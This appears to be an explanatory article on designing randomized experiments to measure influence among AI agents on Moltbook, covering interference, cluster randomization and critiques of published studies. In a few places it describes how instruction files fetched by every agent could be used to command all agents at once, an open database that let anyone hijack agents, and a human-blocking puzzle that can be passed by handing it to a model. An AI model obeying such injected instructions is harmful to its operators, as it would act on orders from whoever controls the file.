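# Randomized experiments on platforms where AI agents interact

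## How agent platforms work and what a randomized experiment adds

An agent platform is an online service whose posts, votes and replies come mainly from AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and memory and takes actions, such as posting, without a person approving each one. The best-known agent platform is Moltbook, a discussion site laid out like Reddit, which opened in January 2026 and has belonged to Meta since March 2026. Much of the research interest in such sites is in whether agents influence one another. If an agent publishes a post and several hundred similar posts appear over the next few days, it is hard to tell whether the first post caused the rest.

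When hundreds of posts share a theme, it may have spread from one agent to others that read about it and took it up. But the same posts could come from one agent repeating itself, or from many agents that share a base model (the language model that drives an agent) and would have arrived at the theme anyway. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined clusters of similar Moltbook posts that looked like an idea spreading. The posts came mostly from one agent or a few, and the clusters ended when those agents stopped.

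A randomized experiment directly tests whether a post affects what agents write. The researcher randomly chooses which agents see the post, then compares what the two groups write afterward.

### One agent's visit

Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and is responsible for it. Most operators on Moltbook use OpenClaw, a free program that runs continuously on the operator's own machine and carries out tasks using a language model. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined in the site's first days. The operator sent the agent a link to skill.md, a text file of instructions on Moltbook's server. The agent followed the instructions, registered an account and sent back a claim link. The operator then proved ownership with a public post on X.

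The same file also includes an instruction for the agent to add an entry to its list of recurring tasks. Under that entry, if at least four hours have passed since its last visit, the agent should fetch a second file, heartbeat.md, follow it, and record the time. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform company, which owns and runs the site, shortened the interval to thirty minutes in early February.

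From then on, a visit goes roughly as follows. OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, prompts the agent to run through its task list, by default every half hour. When the agent reaches the Moltbook entry, it compares the noted time with the clock. If a visit is due, it downloads a fresh copy of heartbeat.md and works down the checklist. Glama's *Moltbook* gives the order of steps in an early version of that checklist. The agent checks once a day for newer instructions, confirms that its operator has claimed it, and looks at its private messages. Next it reads the feed, the ordered list of posts that the platform shows it. It considers writing a post if a day has passed since its last one, then explores, comments, votes and follows other agents. It contacts the operator only when something needs a person, such as a request to open a private conversation. It then does nothing more on Moltbook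 until the next heartbeat.

Nearly everything an agent learns about the other agents on the site comes from that short visit. A researcher who knows what the platform served during the visit therefore has a good idea of what the agent was exposed to, which is seldom true of a person scrolling on a phone. The platform company also has unusual control over the agents, because editing one file changes the routine of every agent that fetches it. Willison pointed out on the site's third day that a hostile owner or an intruder could use this to send orders to all of them at once.

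Operators also steer their agents, some much more than others. The German broadcaster DW cited a blogger who expected instructions to range from "post about whatever you want" to a set topic. An academic at the University of Chicago told DW that a few posts could be traced directly to people marketing products. Outside readers can't see which kind of instruction is behind a given post.

### Moltbook's history and size

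Matt Schlicht, who had an AI assistant write the site's code, launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. Two days later its home page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts, according to Willison. On January 31, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed that the site had left a database open, which let anyone take over an agent and post as it. Moltbook went offline for a time, closed the hole and replaced the keys agents use to identify themselves to the site.

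The security firm Wiz published its own review within days. Its researcher Gal Nagli had gained the ability to edit any existing post. According to Fortune (2026), he said there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Moltbook later added a puzzle meant to let language models in and keep people out, but a person can give the puzzle to a model to solve. In records from the first week, the name on a post is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it.

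Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026, for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into the company's Superintelligence Labs. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* that Mark Zuckerberg spoke in October of "billions of Muses in a network at scale". Muse is Meta's own agent. Yildirim notes that it is still unclear what those agents would do together. Even so, such a network would raise the question of influence on a far larger scale than Moltbook does.

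In early June 2026 Moltbook claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about one in fourteen, were human-verified. The total is a poor measure of the platform's size because one person can register many agents. Fortune reported that Nagli had a single agent register a million accounts, and that about 17,000 people owned the 1.6 million agents registered by early February.

A better measure is the number of agents that have ever posted or commented. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 by October 6, 2026, with 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments between them. At that date the site still received about 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but from far fewer agents. The number active in a given week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold, and only a few tens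 of agents a day now post or comment for the first time. An experiment run on the site this autumn could have reached perhaps 12,000 agents in a week at most.

### What the agents did in the first forty days

Zerhoudi and colleagues give the most detailed picture of activity, based on 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Their data cover only the first 40 days, up to March 9, 2026, a period that includes the launch rush and ends just before Meta's purchase. The platform company also changed its instruction files six times during those 40 days, which visibly affected activity. The averages are therefore not a reliable description of Moltbook today.

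No one commented on 59.6% of posts. Among the rest, the median wait for the first comment was 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this speed as a sign of automated responders. On its own, the speed is weaker evidence than it seems, because thousands of ordinary agents checking in at staggered times would also produce quick replies. If 15,000 agents each visit every half hour, about eight arrive every second.

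Among the hundred most active agents that lasted to the end of the period, more than a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second, and one agent took 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds. A model can't read a feed and compose an answer that quickly, which suggests that some of these accounts are run by scripts. Such accounts probably can't be influenced by what other agents write, so including many of them in an experiment will make any real effect among the others look smaller than it is.

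Conversations on Moltbook hardly developed. In 85.6% of threads with at least one comment, every comment replied to the original post. This is partly because the median thread had only two commenters, but the crawler may also have contributed by missing some nested comments. De Marzo and colleagues, whose crawler fetched long threads in several requests, found that only 13.2% of discussions with 25 or more comments had no replies to other comments. These longer discussions still had a median depth of only three levels, regardless of size.

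Comments received few votes, and 97.3% got no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the checklist, which they say did not include upvoting as an explicit step until the platform company redesigned it around March 1. But Glama's outline of an early version lists upvoting, alongside commenting and following, so their explanation may be too simple. A researcher who planned to measure influence by upvotes on comments would have had very little data.

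Agents also rarely answered one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,151,825 links, each running from one agent to another it had interacted with. Only 3.3% were reciprocated, compared with a usual 30 to 60% in human online communities. The pattern continued after the launch period. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, followed Moltbook to the end of July and compared it with Reddit in the first half of 2008, when Reddit's users could first create communities. Moltbook had many more cases than Reddit of one agent or user commenting on two others who neither replied nor had any contact with each other, while Reddit had more two-way exchanges.

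Agents also drop out. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped by the end of the 40 days. That figure may overstate dropout, because two days of silence counted as stopping, and an operator who shut down a laptop for a long weekend could have caused that. But a longer record also suggests that most agents don't stay active for long. Di Ciocco and colleagues grouped accounts by the time between first and last post, in five-day steps, and the counts fell from tens of thousands for spans under two weeks to hundreds for spans of three months or more. An experimenter who waits a month before measuring the outcome will lose many of the subjects.

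An agent on Moltbook can read a post, take up its theme and write about it elsewhere without commenting, voting or following. The public record then contains no link between the post and what the agent wrote, so these figures aren't enough to conclude that agents ignore one another.

### What random assignment adds

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher working with a platform company tests whether a post urging agents to keep a public log of their mistakes leads other agents to write about their own. The researcher randomly assigns 500 of 1,000 agents to the treatment group, which receives the change under study, and the other 500 to the control group. Both groups get the same feed, except that the treatment group's feed includes the post. A week later, 60 agents in the treatment group and 30 in the control group have written about a mistake of their own.

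That is 12% of the treated agents and 6% of the control group. The estimated average effect is the difference, six percentage points, which means that showing the post to a hundred agents led to about six more agents writing similar posts. Someone who had watched only the treated agents might well have attributed all sixty of their similar posts to the first one. The control group suggests that about thirty of those agents would have written one anyway, and that the first post caused only about thirty more to do so.

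The same idea in symbols makes clear what the experiment estimates. For each agent *i*, let *Y*ᵢ(1) equal 1 if the agent would write about a mistake after being shown the post, and 0 if it would not. Let *Y*ᵢ(0) be the corresponding value if the platform never shows it the post. The effect on that agent is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0), and nobody can observe it, because in any given week the agent either gets the post or doesn't. The average effect is the mean of these differences over all 1,000 agents. Subtracting the control group's mean from the treatment group's mean estimates it, even though every single difference stays hidden. (The average can conceal a good deal. Six points could mean that the post drew in six agents in every hundred, or that it drew in ten and put off four.)

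Random assignment lets the researcher estimate the post's effect by subtracting one group's result from the other's. If the researcher had instead compared agents that came across the post by themselves with agents that never did, the first group would have included a disproportionate number whose operators had told them to write about errors and reliability. Those agents would have written such posts anyway. Random assignment does not depend on an agent's traits, so operators' instructions, base models, hours of activity and unrecorded traits all tend to be balanced between the groups. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance. It tends to shrink as the groups grow, and the researcher can calculate its likely size.

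In the invented case, that calculation gives a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 9.5 points, so the post very probably had some effect. With 50 agents in each group and the same percentages, the standard error would be 5.7 points, and the result would be compatible with no effect.

The arithmetic also assumes that treating one agent doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful on an agent platform. The sixty treated agents published their posts on the same site that the control agents read. If some control agents saw those posts and imitated them, part of the thirty was a result of the treatment, and six points understates the original post's effect. When one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome, this is called interference. A drug trial can often neglect it, because one patient's pill rarely affects another patient's blood pressure. Agents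 on a platform, however, read what other agents write, and the experiment is trying to detect influence between them.

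## Why activity records do not show who influenced whom

Finding agents that behave alike and checking which acted first doesn't show who influenced whom, because influence is only one of several things that make agents behave alike. On Moltbook, this kind of search is easier than running an experiment, which needs access and planning, because posts, comments and vote totals are public and researchers have already copied millions of them.

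### Six explanations for the same two posts

Suppose agent A posts about keeping a log of its mistakes, and two days later agent B posts about doing the same. A may have influenced B, if B read A's post and adopted the idea, but at least five other explanations would fit the same record.

Agents may post about the same theme because they share a base model that tends to produce it when no topic is given. Researchers can rarely check this because few agents name their model. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% did, and that 89% of those named Claude.

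Both agents may also have followed the platform's instructions. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, points out that skill.md suggested sharing something "you helped your human with today". The phrase "my human" and its variants appeared in 17.2% of posts in the first days. Anyone who hadn't read the file could have concluded that agents were copying the phrase from each other.

An outside event can make many agents active at once. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports about 400 new posts on January 29 and about 7,400 on January 30, the day the site drew wide attention. Most of that rise surely came from people hearing about Moltbook and signing up their agents.

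One person may also have prompted both A and B. Li found that 6,823 of 22,020 early agents had names that fell into batches, such as MoltBot_1 and MoltBot_2, which suggests that the same people registered them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that Moltbook does not restrict human participation, so people can also take part directly.

The last possibility is that like-minded agents gather in the same place. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 42 Moltbook communities over 18 weeks. They scored how close posts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. A newcomer's first post scored 0.47 against the average post in the community it joined, and 0.34 against that of another community picked at random. Agents that stayed for ten weeks or more did not grow more alike. They conclude that communities become distinctive through who arrives and who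 stays, though they call their analysis mostly correlational. But an agent can read a community's posts just before writing its first one, so the 0.47 may already include some influence.

### Why more records would not settle it

The economist Charles Manski described one form of the difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. A group's average behaviour and the behaviour of its members move together because the members make up the average, so an observer can't tell from this which one drives the other. Someone who knew nothing of optics would have the same trouble with a person and their mirror image.

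A simplified version of Manski's model shows where the information runs out. Let *y*ᵢ be the number of posts about security that agent *i* writes in a week, and *z*ᵢ the number its operator's instructions call for. Let *ȳ* and *z̄* be the averages of these in the agent's community. Suppose that

*y*ᵢ = *βȳ* + *γz̄* + *z*ᵢ

Here *β* is the influence of other agents' posts. The term with *γ* covers any other effect of the community's make-up, such as posted rules that reflect what the average operator wants. Averaging over the community gives *ȳ* = (1 + *γ*)*z̄* / (1 − *β*). The average number of posts is therefore a fixed multiple of the average instruction, so the two always change together.

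In a community where *z̄* is 3, *β* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0, agents average 6 posts, and an agent whose own instructions call for 2 posts writes 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 5. If *β* is 0 and *γ* is 1 instead, the agents ignore one another's posts, but the community still averages 6 and this agent writes 3 + 2 = 5. The two cases produce the same number of posts for every agent in every community, so more of the same data can't distinguish them.

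Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas proved in 2011 that influence and homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate, are generically confounded in observational data on networks. Although a cause comes before its effect, timestamps therefore usually can't show who influenced whom.

Suppose the operators of agents A and B both trade cryptocurrency, but no record shows this. Their shared interest leads the two agents to comment in the same threads, which a researcher records as a tie between them. It also leads both to write about a new token. A checks the site every half hour and B every four hours, so A usually posts first. Even if B has never read A's posts, they will predict B's after the researcher controls for everything B wrote earlier, because they carry information about the shared interest.

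A researcher could separate influence from similarity by measuring every trait that affects both ties and behaviour. *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations* (2016) proves that, under certain assumptions, unmeasured traits can be inferred from an individual's place in the network. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence* (2024) extends the idea to several networks at once. Both methods need a network that reflects similarity, and Moltbook's public data are poorly suited to building one. The site's data interface gives the number of an agent's followers but not the full list of who follows whom. Comments could serve as ties instead, but Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents took place on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, which the commenter had probably just come across in the feed. Such ties may reflect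 little more than when the agents happened to visit the site.

The records are also incomplete. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), the dataset behind *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, can collect at most about 36,000 posts a day. On February 9, agents published 371,085 posts, and the archive collected fewer than a tenth of them. An agent may therefore have copied a post that the archive doesn't contain.

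### Two readings of Moltbook

Two papers from February 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether Moltbook's agents respond to one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged ten public datasets into a record of 148,335 agents and about a million posts, up to February 28. They report that agents post more after a success and that hostility spreads within threads.

To test the effect of success on output, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated the share of the agent's posts that came after it. They take a share above one half as a sign that the reward raised output. The share averaged about 60% among agents with the highest karma, Moltbook's running score of approval, and about 35% among agents with a karma of 5.

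But the analysis had no comparison group. If the top score fell at random on one of an agent's ten posts, an average of 4.5 posts, or 45% of the total, would come after it. Top scores probably don't fall at random, though. An agent that joined in the launch rush, when far more agents were around to vote, would tend to get its best score early and do most of its posting later, whether or not the votes influenced it. Many agents also began minting a token called mbc-20, which accounted for 356,389 posts on February 9 alone. An agent that had a popular post in the first week and then took up minting would seem to have responded strongly to that post's score.

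Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less like their own profile after their top post than before it. This may reflect a general drift over time rather than a response to reward. In the same data, among agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the profile fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, a comparison that did not take rewards into account.

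A language model labelled each post and comment as hostile if it was openly antagonistic towards another agent. Comments were hostile 13.7% of the time under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% under other posts. After a hostile early comment, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The later commenters may have picked up the tone, but a subject that provokes hostility would produce hostile posts and comments even if none of the commenters had read one another.

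In the other paper, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents up to February 8. They took an agent's posts ten at a time and picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst. Then they measured whether the next ten posts moved towards the best and away from the worst. If the distance in meaning to the best posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the distance to the worst grows from 0.30 to 0.32, net progress is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results largely overlapped, and both centred on zero.

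They tested comments in a similar way. When an agent commented on a post, they compared its previous twenty posts with its next twenty to see whether the later ones were more similar to that post. The control was a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. They again found no shift and concluded that agents interact without influencing one another.

This is the stronger of the two designs because each test has a baseline, but its null result is weaker evidence than it looks. The feedback test needs at least 20 posts from an agent and the comment test needs 40, while the average agent in the data wrote 7.5. Both tests describe a very active minority, in which scripts are probably common. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" posts in a batch of ten may often have had nearly the same score. In the comment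 test, the agent could have read the comparison post too. If agents absorb a little of everything in the feed, the shift would be the same for both posts and the difference would be zero. Language models do conform to a group in laboratory studies, so an influence of exactly zero on Moltbook would be surprising.

Both papers could be right, since the clearest claim Feng and colleagues make in *MoltNet* is about how much agents post, while Li, Li and Zhou's paper is about what they write. To test both, a researcher could add upvotes to randomly chosen posts, leave comparable posts alone, and track the agents that wrote both groups of posts for a week. If the agents that received extra upvotes posted more, that would support Feng and colleagues. If their new posts also resembled the upvoted ones more than chance would predict, Li, Li and Zhou would have missed a real effect.

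To study hostility, the platform company could instead hide a hostile early reply from a random half of the agents that open the thread, then compare what the two halves write. For the comment test, it could place a post in only some agents' feeds and compare those agents with ones that never saw it.

### Posting intervals and the February shutdown

Both papers treat an agent's posts as its own work. Li asked how many posts came from agents acting on their own and how many from people telling them what to post. The current version of Li's paper covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents up to February 10.

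Li expects an agent that acts only on its heartbeat to post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in to break that rhythm. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. An agent with gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours has a mean gap of 4 hours and a standard deviation of about 0.35, so its coefficient is 0.09. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 5.8, so its coefficient is 1.44.

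Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell between. The other 82% of agents had posted too seldom to classify. (Parts of the paper still use an earlier count, which included agents with only three posts and gave 26.5% and 36.8%.)

The heartbeat schedules visits, however, and an agent can visit without posting, so its posts can be irregular even if nobody interferes. The time between visits also changed from four hours to half an hour on February 5, during Li's study. An agent that posted at every visit, with ten gaps of four hours and then forty of half an hour, would have a coefficient of 1.17 and count as human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts had irregular timing, with coefficients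 above 0.7, yet these accounts acted so fast that they were almost certainly automated.

Technical problems also make an autonomous agent's activity irregular. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes. When a session hit a rate limit or ran short of server resources, they restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Li acknowledges that the classification can also fail in the other direction, because a person can schedule prompts at regular times.

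Li had no posts known to be human-prompted to check the method against. Signs of prompting in the text, such as promotional phrases or reports of a finished task, showed no significant association with the timing classes. Li therefore relies mainly on a natural experiment, a change that the researcher did not make but can use to estimate an effect. Moltbook reset all keys after the security breach, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand when the site came back online. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that agents under close human direction came back first, and that the coefficient therefore measures human influence.

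The dates of the shutdown are uncertain. Li gives its length as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper, 17:35 UTC on January 31 and 13:25 UTC on February 3, are almost 68 hours apart. The longer span would include all of February 2, but Li, Li and Zhou counted 19,753 active agents that day, and Li's own data also contain comments from then.

The comparison also has problems. The 36.9% matches the earlier count, but the current figure for all classified agents is 54.8%, which narrows the gap considerably. Li also reports that regular agents rose from 9.2% of active authors just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to scheduled agents resuming before people did. This contradicts the claim that human-influenced agents returned first, yet Li treats both findings as support for the method.

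A more basic flaw is that the shutdown itself makes timing irregular. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one gap of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. Li describes removing only gaps shorter than a second. Any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown would have this long gap, while the thousands that joined later would not. If most of the early returners were established agents, that alone could explain much of the difference.

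Even if the 87.7% figure were sound, it would show only which operators noticed the reset and reconnected quickly. An attentive operator may still let the agent write every post. The shutdown also cannot show what human prompting contributed to the site's content, because it affected all agents at once and left no control group. Li found that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06% after the restart, and interprets this as a sign that they depended on human effort. Fading press interest or a flood of other posts could also have lowered the share. If the platform company had reset the keys of only a random half of the agents, the other half would have served as a control group.

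Li's best-known conclusion is that people started the themes that made Moltbook famous, such as the mock religion Crustafarianism. Of six such themes, three began with an irregular account, one with an account in the middle range and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. None of the four classified accounts was clearly regular, but only 15.3% of all classified agents were, so four drawn at random would include no regular account about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

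Timing is better evidence when it links accounts to one another. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected by February 5, nearly all of them on that day. On the 877 posts where two or more of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Separate operators are unlikely to produce such short gaps by chance, so a single script probably ran all four accounts, although their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts.

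The four accounts' share of comments then fell from 32.1% to 0.5% between February 5 and 10. Li says they practically stopped and describes no action against them by the platform company. But Li collected every comment only until February 5, and afterwards favoured posts that already had at least 20 comments. The four accounts had mostly commented on new posts with few upvotes, so Li may have missed some of their later comments.

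## Choosing what to randomize when agents affect one another

When control agents can read what treated agents write, a simple comparison of the two groups can miss much of the effect. How much it misses depends on what the researcher randomizes.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents will adopt a new phrase if the platform shows it to them, so the platform shows it to a treatment group. Suppose also that an agent has a 0.10 chance of adopting the phrase if neither it nor any of its contacts (the agents whose posts it reads) are in that group. Being in the group raises the chance by 0.20. Having contacts in the group raises it by up to 0.30 more, in proportion to the share of the agent's contacts who are in it.

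The researcher treats half the agents at random. On average, half of an agent's contacts are then in the treatment group, whichever group the agent itself is in. The two groups adopt the phrase at these rates:

- Treatment: 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.45
- Control: 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.25

The difference between the two groups is 0.20. But if the platform showed the phrase to every agent, 0.60 of them would adopt it, and if it showed the phrase to none, 0.10 would, a difference of 0.50. The experiment misses 0.30 because contacts raised adoption by 0.15 in both groups, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's removed that increase. Adding more agents would make the estimate of 0.20 more precise but would not move it closer to 0.50.

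The 0.20 still correctly measures how showing the phrase to an agent changes that agent's own behaviour while half of the others also see it. A platform company deciding whether to show the phrase to everyone needs the 0.50.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. Imagine that agents comment on 40% of posts and can't comment on more. If the platform moves a random half of posts to the top of the feed, 50% of those might get a comment and only 30% of the rest. The difference is 20 points, although the total number of posts with comments hasn't changed. Moltbook's agents seem to have a similar limit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with at least one comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% after the February change to half-hourly visits, because posts multiplied faster than comments.

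### Six possible units

| Unit | What the researcher can learn | How interference enters |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Whether a change to a post, such as an added vote, affects the response to it | Posts compete for places in the feed and for commenters |
| Thread | Whether an early comment changes the rest of the discussion | Agents comment in several threads and can carry a tone or idea between them |
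| Agent | Whether seeing something changes what an agent writes | Control agents read what treated agents write |
| Operator | What happens when all of one person's agents get the change | Agents of different operators still read one another, and operators may talk |
| Community | What happens when a whole community gets the change | Agents read and post in more than one community |
| Time period | What happens when the whole platform gets the change | Posts and memories from one period last into the next |

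When the randomized units are small, agents in one unit can easily influence agents in another. Larger units keep more of that influence inside them, but there are fewer to compare, so estimates are less precise.

The choice between assigning agents and assigning operators matters most when one operator runs several agents. An operator who sees one agent use the new phrase might like it and add it to the instructions of all the others, including those in the control group. Assigning all of an operator's agents to the same group keeps this copying from distorting the comparison.

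### Sorting agents by what reached them

One remedy leaves the assignment as it is and changes the analysis. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, describe an exposure mapping, a rule that turns the list of treated agents and the network of contacts into a few conditions. A simple version has four:

- The agent is treated and so is at least one contact.
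- The agent is treated but no contact is.
- The agent is untreated but at least one contact is treated.
- Neither the agent nor any contact is treated.

The researcher then compares agents in different conditions. For example, comparing untreated agents with and without a treated contact gives an estimate of the influence between agents.

Agents don't all have the same chance of ending up in each condition. When the researcher treats half the agents at random, an agent with one contact has a one in four chance that neither it nor its contact is treated. For an agent with ten contacts, the chance that the whole group is untreated is 1 in 2,048. The untreated, unexposed agents will therefore mostly be ones that read few others, and they may be unusual in other ways. The researcher can correct for this by weighting each agent by the inverse of its chance of being in its condition, so an untreated,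 unexposed agent with one contact counts four times. The researcher can calculate these chances exactly or estimate them by simulating the assignment thousands of times.

Aronow and Samii simulated an experiment on real friendship networks from American schools to show how much the weights matter. The outcome was the number of after-school activities a student joined, and they set the effect of having a treated friend at about half an activity. An unweighted comparison overestimated this effect by 0.42 activities, nearly doubling it, because students with many friends were more likely to have a treated friend and also joined more activities. The weighted estimates showed no noticeable bias.

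They also analysed a real experiment with 56 middle schools. Half of the schools hosted a programme against student conflict, and a random half of the eligible students in those schools took part. Students could wear a wristband to show support. Almost no eligible students in the other schools wore one. Participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to wear one than those students were, and non-participants with a participating friend were about 15 points more likely. Comparing participants only with these friends would have made the programme's effect look half as large as it was. Eligible students in the host schools who had no link to a participant showed an increase of about 6 points, but the interval ran from roughly −7 to 18, so there may have been no effect on them.

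The method depends on choosing the right mapping. If agents also respond to contacts of contacts, some agents in the "unexposed" condition have been exposed, and the estimate mixes different levels of exposure. On Moltbook, an outside researcher would have to guess each agent's contacts from comments, because only the platform company knows which posts it served to which agent. The usual confidence intervals are also valid only if each agent's exposure depends on a limited number of others. Aronow and Samii point out that this condition fails if treating one unit changes the exposure of all units. A post at the top of everyone's feed comes close to doing that.

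### Keeping contacts in the same group

Even with the right mapping, few agents may end up in the conditions that matter most. If 10,000 agents have ten contacts each and the researcher treats half of them at random, about five agents will be treated along with all their contacts, and about five will be untreated along with all of theirs. An estimate of the 0.50 would therefore depend on about ten agents.

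In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) proposed changing the assignment instead. Their aim was to compare two universes, one in which everyone has a new feature and one in which no one does. The researcher maps who is in contact with whom and divides the network into clusters so that most contacts are within a cluster. A coin flip for each cluster then decides whether all its members get the treatment. In the analysis, the researcher keeps only the agents whose contacts all, or nearly all, got the same assignment as they did, and weights them as before.

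If an agent and its ten contacts fall into only two clusters, and each cluster has an even chance of treatment, the chance that all eleven are treated is 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 2,048 if each agent is assigned separately. Ugander and colleagues proved that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of contacts under separate assignment. With well-chosen clusters, it grows only in proportion to that number, provided the network doesn't expand too quickly from one step to the next.

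In the phrase example, a simple comparison of treated and control clusters gives 0.20 + 0.30*s*, where *s* is the share of an agent's contacts in its own cluster. If *s* is 0.8, the estimate is 0.44, close to the true 0.50. If *s* is 0.3, it is only 0.29.

In simulations from *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014), cluster assignment reduced bias most when contacts were tightly knit and influence was strong. It also helped more than adjusting the analysis afterwards, which often reduced precision so much that a simple comparison had less error overall. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) notes that if the exposure mapping is wrong, neither individual nor cluster assignment gives an unbiased estimate, though cluster assignment can still reduce the bias if interference always pushes outcomes in the same direction.

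### Varying the share of agents treated

Cluster assignment brings the estimate closer to the full effect, but doesn't show how much of that effect came from other agents. In 2008, the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran described a way to separate that part from the effect of an agent's own treatment. The review *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) lists their paper among those that began serious work on interference.

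Their design has two stages. The researcher first randomly assigns each group a share to treat, such as 20% or 80%, and then randomly picks that share of the group's members. In the phrase example, if agents read only others in their own group, the results are:

| Share of group treated | Treated agents | Untreated agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

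The difference within each row is the effect of seeing the phrase directly. The untreated agents in the two rows differ by 0.18, which can only come from other agents, because the platform showed the phrase to neither group. The share treated differs by 60 percentage points between the rows. If influence grows linearly with that share, treating everyone would add 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.30 through contacts. Adding the direct effect of 0.20 gives the full 0.50. A third share would help test the assumption of linearity, which may well be wrong if agents take up a phrase only after seeing it several times.

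Researchers used this design in a health trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*. They randomly assigned each village a dosage, the share of its households to treat, and then picked the households at random. They assumed that families could influence others in the same village but not in other villages. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this assumption partial interference. The assumption is reasonable for villages some distance apart, but harder to defend for communities on one website.

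### Dividing up Moltbook

Researchers could randomize Moltbook by community, but its communities are very unequal in size. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that one community, m/general, held 831,889 posts, or 63.4% of the total, while the median community held two. If a researcher randomly assigns each community to treatment or control, the group that gets m/general will have most of the platform's posts, and the other group will have no comparable community.

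Much of the imbalance comes from automated posts that mint cryptocurrency tokens, which made up 64.1% of posts in m/general. Zerhoudi and colleagues put m/general's share of the platform's posts at about 23% without them, but they seem to have removed these posts from the community's count and not from the platform's total. Removing them from both gives about 38%, which is still far too much for one cluster. The researcher could leave m/general out, but only 863 of the 5,400 communities reached about ten posts in forty days, and the result wouldn't apply to the place where most agents post.

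The network of replies is also hard to divide. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* covers the first three and a half days, when over 97% of the agents belonged to a single connected component, with an average of 2.91 steps between any two. The most active agents mostly interacted with agents that did little, so almost any division would cut links to a few very busy accounts.

An algorithm found 14 groups in this network, with a modularity of 0.303. Modularity is the share of links within groups minus the share expected if agents linked at random. If the groups had equal numbers of links, about 7% of links would fall within groups by chance, so the actual share would be about 37%. In the phrase example, clusters with *s* = 0.37 would give an estimate of 0.31, closer to the naive 0.20 than to the true 0.50. Unequal groups would keep more links inside but be harder to compare, and 14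 is already a small number to randomize.

Because the feed on Moltbook largely determines which agents read each other's posts, the platform company could divide agents at random into 100 groups and, during the experiment, show each agent only posts from its own group. Human social networks mostly lack this option because friends on them already know each other. Influence through the site would then stay inside the groups, and comparing treated and untreated groups could recover the full 0.50. With about 12,000 active agents a week, each group would have about 120. However, agents would be using a much smaller platform than the real one, and an idea might spread differently there.

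### Switching the whole platform on and off

A researcher can randomize time periods instead of agents, flipping a coin for each period to decide whether the whole platform gets the change. All agents are in the same condition during any period, so they never read new posts from agents in the other condition.

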